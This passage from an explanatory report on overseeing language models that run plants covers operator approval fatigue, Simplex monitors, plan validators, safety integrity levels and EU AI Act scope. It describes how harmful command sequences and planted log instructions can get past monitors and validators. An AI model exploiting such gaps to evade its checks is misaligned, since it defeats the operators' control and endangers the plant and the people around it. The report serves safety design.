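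A full review takes 140 seconds in this example, so an operator who did nothing else could complete about 25 an hour. If the model sent 60 proposals an hour, the operator would have one minute for each, just enough to notice it, read it and act, but not to check an instrument or think. The operator would still approve every command, but only as a formality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which approving each decision is the strongest form of human control but turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions.

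Approval can also become a formality when operators have plenty of time, because mistakes are rare. If a model makes 20 proposals a shift and one in 1,000 is wrong, the operator will see a bad one about every 50 shifts. A better model is therefore harder to supervise, though it can still be safer overall. Suppose a poor model gets one proposal in 100 wrong and an alert operator catches half of the mistakes. Five bad commands then reach the plant for every 1,000 proposals. If the better model gets one in 1,000 wrong and its operator catches only 5 percent of the mistakes, fewer than one bad command reaches the plant for every 1,000 proposals. The improvement comes almost entirely from the model, so the plant's owner shouldn't count the operator as a second layer of protection.

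How useful human approval is depends on how fast the process moves. In the simulation, the plant stops about 39 minutes after pump P-203A fails, so the operator has time to call a colleague in the plant before deciding. The traffic-light models chose a phase every five seconds, too fast for a person to approve each one. Knight Capital's faulty program made about 1,500 trades a second. At that speed, people can set limits beforehand or shut the program down, but they can't judge individual trades. Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and failure would be unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process.

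### Do operators lose their skills?

The best evidence of lost skill comes from medicine and doesn't involve language models. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so differences between the patients could explain part of the drop.

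Language models may also prevent people from learning skills in the first place. *Trusting the Tool* mentions recent research on office work in which fluent assistance made people feel they understood a subject well, even though they learned the least. An operator trained with such assistance might feel confident about taking over a plant but be unable to do it.

CISA and its partners list the loss of manual operating skills among the risks of AI in industrial plants, but they give no measurements. The loss could take years to appear. Bainbridge noted that the first operators to monitor automated plants relied on skills they had learned by running them by hand, which their successors would never have learned. A trial of a language model with today's operators would miss this loss because they learned to do the work without the model.

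### When assistance helps

Advice can make operators faster and more accurate. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of support in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The study had 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, and its analysis included 87 of them. One group had ordinary alarms, and a second had alarms filtered by importance. A third had filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had both of these and an AI system that detected faults early, explained the likely consequences and gave a shortened list of steps.

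In two fairly simple faults, people using the AI system reacted and recovered faster than those using on-screen procedures, and they set off fewer alarms. In a harder fault with a flood of alarms, the AI system did not significantly improve error rates or consequences. The researchers don't describe the system as a language model. None of the scenarios was designed to test wrong advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice it.

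Older flight research that Bainbridge reviews found the opposite pattern: an autopilot made performance worse in a simple task and better in a complex cockpit simulation. This may be because an autopilot takes over part of the work, while an advisory system gives a busy person more to read. In another study she mentions, performance fell with computer assistance because people still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer.

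### Making the check worth having

A control room could ask the operator to name the likely fault before showing the model's diagnosis. In studies summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. If naming the fault took 20 seconds, the operator would have time to do it in the pump example, but hardly any time if the model also used a digital twin.

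The screen could also show several possible diagnoses. In the acetone plant, simple diagnosis software ranked a true fault first in only 14 of 20 scenarios, but its top three included one in all 20. An operator who saw all three diagnoses would have a reason to check the instruments that can tell them apart.

Operators may catch mistakes more easily if the system shows what a decision was based on than if it gives a paragraph of reasons. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes sessions in which air traffic controllers watched software agents direct simulated aircraft. The screen showed which other aircraft an agent had treated as relevant. Controllers could see that one agent had been too cautious about a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one. The speed difference was only 12 knots, which closes the gap by one nautical mile every five minutes.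 However, the controllers were not managing live traffic, and a language model's list of relevant aircraft might not match what actually influenced its decision.

Operators would have more time to review each approval request if there were fewer of them. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans but only 3 percent of its individual permission requests. Users may have rejected some of those plans because they changed their minds, not because the plans contained errors. Still, a plant could ask operators to approve a whole recovery plan at once and require new approval for any departure from it.

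Filtering alarms may also help. In the formaldehyde experiment, people with filtered alarms made fewer errors during the alarm flood than those without. This result is uncertain because it was one of 31 comparisons between the two groups, and one or two of those would probably look significant by chance. A model that adds false alarms would reduce any such benefit.

Bainbridge's remedy for lost skill was to have operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator. Simulator sessions could include wrong proposals from the model, so that operators learn what a convincing mistake looks like. She warned against artificially raising the failure rate in a working system to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting the system. A simulator also can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators would need to practise general methods of diagnosis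 as well as particular responses. Plants where the model is hardly ever wrong may need this training most, since their operators get the least practice on the job.

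## Can checks around the model contain its failures, and can that be proved?

Software can also check a model's commands, without the lapses in attention that a human operator can have on a night shift. In the usual design, a complicated program that nobody fully trusts proposes actions, and a much simpler program that engineers have verified approves or blocks them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The language model may be the most capable component, but it controls the equipment only while the simpler program allows it.

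### Switching before it is too late

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, from the 1990s. A high-performance controller, here the language model, normally runs the process. A backup controller performs less well, but engineers have proved that it keeps the process within safe limits. A monitor watches the process and switches to the backup when necessary. *S3A* (2012) describes the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics among its uses.

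The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent a failure. A car one metre from a wall at 100 km/h hasn't crashed yet, but braking can't stop it in time. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, therefore distinguishes the safe region from a smaller recovery region, which contains only the states from which the backup can always keep the system safe. The monitor switches at the edge of the recovery region.

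Suppose a tank overflows at 200 cm. With the inlet valve fully open and the outlet blocked, the level rises by r = 4 cm a minute. The backup controller simply closes the inlet, which takes t = 3 minutes. If the flow falls steadily as the valve closes, the level rises another 4 × 3/2 = 6 cm, so the backup can recover from any level up to 194 cm. The monitor checks the level once a minute (Δt = 1), and the water can rise 4 cm between checks. It therefore has to switch at

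200 − r·(t/2 + Δt) = 200 − 4 × (1.5 + 1) = 190 cm

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the same kind of margin, based on how fast the system can change and the time between checks.

This protection works whatever caused the model's mistake, because the monitor reads only the level. It closes the valve at 190 cm whether the model misread an alarm, followed an instruction planted in the maintenance log or took four minutes to answer. It also works if the operator replaces the model with a newer one.

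However, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the backup run correctly, and that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If a gauge stuck, like the one at Buncefield, the monitor would not detect the rising water. If the valve took ten minutes to close instead of three, the water would rise 20 cm after the switch and the tank would overflow. A computer crash could also disable the model and the monitor together, so the design in *S3A* puts the monitor and the backup on a separate chip.

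Proving that a backup is safe is much harder for a whole plant than for one tank. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace a proof made in advance. Before each command, software calculates whether the system would stay safe if it carried out the command and then a backup plan. If so, the software allows the command and stores the plan; otherwise, it carries out the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks occasionally gave unsafe commands to groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, but the checks provably prevented collisions. Such a proof depends on the equations that describe the aircraft, which engineers know far better than the state of a plant with an unidentified leak.

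This protection reduces performance. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a Simplex system lets its main controller operate only within the certified region of its backup. If the tank's valve took 15 minutes to close, the monitor would have to switch at 166 cm, and the plant could not use the top sixth of the tank. Jäger and colleagues, who work on mobile robots, reduce this loss by letting the software choose among several verified backups. Another approach is to correct each unsafe command instead of switching controllers, but they note that this can cause chattering, in which the commands change rapidly back and forth. In a plant, that could wear out a valve.

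### Checking a plan before it runs

A Simplex monitor tracks the process, whereas a validator checks the model's plan before any equipment moves. In their tutorial on fault handling, Vyas and colleagues call the validator the most consequential design decision. They argue that the validator, the plant database and the links to existing safety systems affect how the system behaves in practice more than the choice of model family does. They distinguish two kinds of validator.

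A symbolic validator compares the plan with a description of the plant. It rejects a command to start a pump that doesn't exist, or to open a valve that should be closed in the chosen operating mode. These checks take very little computation, so the model can try many times. But they don't account for how the process changes over time. For example, a reactor target of 60 °C may be within the permitted range but unreachable because deposits have reduced cooling and the cooling valve is already fully open.

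A simulation-based validator would catch that, because it tries the plan on a digital twin first. The plan passes only if the plant reaches a safe state in time and stays there, without requiring more than the equipment can deliver. Simulation takes much longer, so the model gets fewer attempts.

When the model gets only a few attempts, a rejection that says which limit was broken, by how much and by which valve helps it far more than a bare "rejected". Vyas and colleagues also suggest giving up when the model keeps making the same type of mistake, rather than after a fixed number of attempts. This fits the earlier experiments, in which the weaker models often repeated a rejected plan.

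Some recoveries need both validators. The model might first switch the plant to a different operating mode, which a symbolic check can approve, and then choose new setpoints, which have to be checked in a simulation. The software has to track which step is being checked, or the model could respond to a rejected setpoint by undoing a correct mode switch. If a plan takes a long time to carry out, software should also compare the plant's behaviour with the prediction and respond when they diverge.

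### What gets past the checks

A rule that checks one command at a time can approve a harmful series of commands. If a model has 40 permitted commands, an engineer can review each one in an afternoon, but not all 40⁵ (about 102 million) possible sequences of five. Limits on total change, like those at the Korean air-drying plant, catch the simplest cases, in which the model keeps moving one setpoint a little further.

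These checks don't catch setpoint changes that do harm only in combination, like those that stopped the plant in OperAItor's failing-vent scenario. Every command in Alhazmi's failed run also passed the automatic checks.

A simulation can test a whole sequence, but the result depends on how much time it covers and whether it includes the right fault. In the leaking drum example, the drum holds 28 kilomoles of liquid and has a low trip limit of 10.59. If the model proposes to stop the distillate and leave the reflux at 80 kilomoles an hour, a leak of 100 kilomoles an hour makes the plan fail after 39 minutes.

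| What the simulation assumes | Predicted change (kilomoles an hour) | Predicted contents at the end (kilomoles) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of 60, looks 30 minutes ahead | +13.2 | 34.6 | Accepts |
| Leak of 100, looks 30 minutes ahead | −26.8 | 14.6 | Accepts |
| Leak of 100, looks 60 minutes ahead | −26.8 | 1.2 | Rejects |

In the first row, the digital twin underestimates the leak. In the second, it models the leak exactly but still accepts the plan, because the simulation ends nine minutes before the drum would run low. Running the simulation longer helps, but it gives small errors in the twin more time to grow.

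Checks can also block good commands. A supervisor that decides every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. If a check wrongly rejected one in 1,000, and each rejection stopped the plant, the plant would stop needlessly about 105 times a year, at a cost of $2.1 million if each stop cost the $20,000 that OperAItor assumed. A well-designed fallback would usually hold the last setpoints instead of stopping the plant, and most decisions in normal running change nothing and would pass. But each shutdown and restart risks an accident, and staff who see frequent false rejections may loosen the check or switch it off.

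### Systems with no safe state

Simplex needs an agreed definition of "unsafe" and a backup that reliably avoids it. Both are available for a tank. For city traffic, the fixed timetable is a plausible backup. A monitor that switched back to it when queues reached a certain length would probably have prevented the language models' worst jams on the Cologne network. But engineers would have to estimate the right length from simulations. Once a queue blocks the junction behind it, the timetable may take a long time to clear it, so nobody can specify the recoverable states as precisely as for a tank.

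Lending has no agreed safe state. Refusing every doubtful loan protects the bank but harms applicants who would have repaid, while approving every doubtful loan helps those applicants but exposes the bank to defaults. A bank can use a fixed scoring rule as a fallback, but whether that rule is safe depends on whether we count the bank's losses, the applicants' losses, or both.

In payments, the backup itself can cause harm. If a bank's monitor delays all large transfers because withdrawals look abnormal, customers may take the delay as a sign of trouble and withdraw more. The recovery region then depends on customers' beliefs, which no sensor measures.

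### When the independent safety system has to act

If the other checks in a plant fail, the safety instrumented system remains in place. The international standard IEC 61508 grades such protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL), based on how often they are allowed to fail.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often or continuously |
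|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

A rating requires more than a good failure record, because the standard also sets rules for how engineers design, write and test the software. The standard's 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

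The model's error rate matters even when the safety system is perfectly independent of it. Suppose a plant's pressure reaches the trip limit once in ten years, and the trip fails once in every 200 times, which is within SIL 2. An accident then happens about once in 2,000 years. If a language model's mistakes bring the pressure to the limit once a year instead, accidents become ten times as frequent, about one in 200 years, even though the safety system works as well as before.

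A model could also reduce the number of trips by starting standby pumps in time, as most of OperAItor's models did in simulation. An operator can therefore learn a lot by comparing how often the safety system has to act before and after a model takes over.

### How many tests would be enough?

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time it handles a fault. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a perfect record, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, satisfies

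(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, an engineer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 faults, the highest failure rate that SIL 3 permits. If the model fails one test, the total rises to about 4,700.

Running 3,000 tests in simulation is affordable. At the prices in Alhazmi's study, they would cost about $7,000 with Claude Sonnet 5 and $210 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A real plant with one serious fault a month would need 250 years to provide as many tests. A model used as a direct controller works continuously, so its target is a failure rate per hour. Showing that it meets the SIL 2 limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours would take 3 million hours, or about 340 years, without a dangerous failure.

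But the tests also have to represent the conditions the model will run in. Suppose they cover the conditions behind 99 percent of a plant's faults, and the model never fails in those but fails half the time in the remaining 1 percent, which nobody thought to test. Its true failure rate is 0.5 percent, five times the limit the engineer claims to have shown, and more tests from the same 99 percent would never reveal it. The main reason for using a language model is to handle unforeseen faults, which are by definition missing from the tests.

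Conventional software has the same problem, as the British flight-plan failure showed, but engineers can read its code and reason about inputs they haven't tried. They can't yet do this with a language model, so its safety case depends much more on tests.

An update can also invalidate old results. Vyas and colleagues recommend fixing the model version, recording it with every decision and replaying a set of recorded faults after each update. They would accept a new version if its plans pass the validator, even if the wording differs from the old version's. This is a sensible way to catch obvious deterioration, but passing 200 recorded faults shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1.5 percent. Operating experience also builds up slowly. If 100 plants have one fault each per month and the supplier changes the model every three months, each version handles only 300 faults, which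 can at best show a failure rate below 1 percent.

It may be easier to test the checks than the model. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an approach in which engineers mainly verify the monitor, the switching logic and the backup controller, so that they can use a main controller they couldn't certify by itself. If a model proposes a harmful plan for one fault in 10, and a validator misses one harmful plan in 100, only one fault in 1,000 leads to harm. Showing this would take roughly 30 tests of the model and 300 of the validator, and engineers could write the harmful plans for the validator's tests themselves.

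This arithmetic assumes that the validator's errors are unrelated to the model's. A fault missing from the plant database is likely to cause errors in both. If the validator missed 20 percent of the harmful plans the model actually proposed, the combined rate would be one in 50. The strongest evidence therefore comes from a Simplex monitor on a simple, well-understood limit, where engineers can prove the result without knowing anything about the model.

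### What authorities and standards require

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, advised against letting language models make safety decisions. Their reasons were that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and that models can invent plausible but false information. The agencies cite no failure rates, and they don't say whether starting a standby pump to avoid a trip counts as a safety decision.

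Much of their practical advice resembles Simplex. They tell operators to set performance and safety thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI control, and to have a way to bypass or replace the AI. They also warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice. The guidance is voluntary.

The European Union's binding AI Act will require suppliers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks, keep technical records, allow human oversight and show that their systems are accurate and robust. High-risk systems include safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity.

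An amending law postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the extra burden on companies partly to late technical standards. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published on 20 November, the new date will apply whether or not the standards are ready.

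The infrastructure category doesn't cover most factories, including a chemical plant like the one in OperAItor. It also doesn't cover payments or trading, although assessments of people's creditworthiness are high-risk under another heading. It does cover traffic lights. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as a high-risk example, and warns that a malfunction in a similar system could cause gridlock and delay ambulances.

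According to the same examples, a system that only warns grid operators of a coming outage is not high-risk, partly because it doesn't act by itself. That exemption may be too generous, given how often people accept wrong advice.

The law is less clear about a model that supervises a waterworks. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used only for automation or better performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier could argue that an independent trip prevents any such danger. The Commission's examples give this argument some support, because they exclude a maintenance tool for gas pipelines partly because separate safety systems keep working. If the argument succeeds, adding good protection around a model could free the supplier from having to show that the model itself is reliable.

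A recital in the original Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds to the uncertainty by describing safety components as "not necessary in order for the system to function". That description hardly fits a model that runs the waterworks. But the Commission's draft guidelines treat supervising another safety system as a safety function, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), so a model that could reset interlocks might be covered. The Commission wrote that draft before the amendment became law.

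The draft would also apply the category only to operators that governments have designated as critical. Systems already in use before December 2027 stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private water company that installed a model in November 2027 could therefore avoid these duties for years, unless it switched to the supplier's next model and that counted as a significant change.

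Technical standards are also incomplete. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a report by two international standards bodies, describes methods for using AI inside a safety function and for protecting AI-controlled equipment with conventional safety functions. A more demanding successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. Its first part sets requirements to use alongside existing safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the German standards institute. The third part, which gives examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

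Aviation keeps its own rules and authorities. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the EU must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules about AI safety components, so the Act will apply to air traffic control only indirectly.

Regulators have long expected catastrophic failures of airliner equipment to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion test hours without such a failure. Manufacturers therefore also rely on a detailed analysis of how each part can fail, and nobody can yet produce a comparable analysis of a language model.
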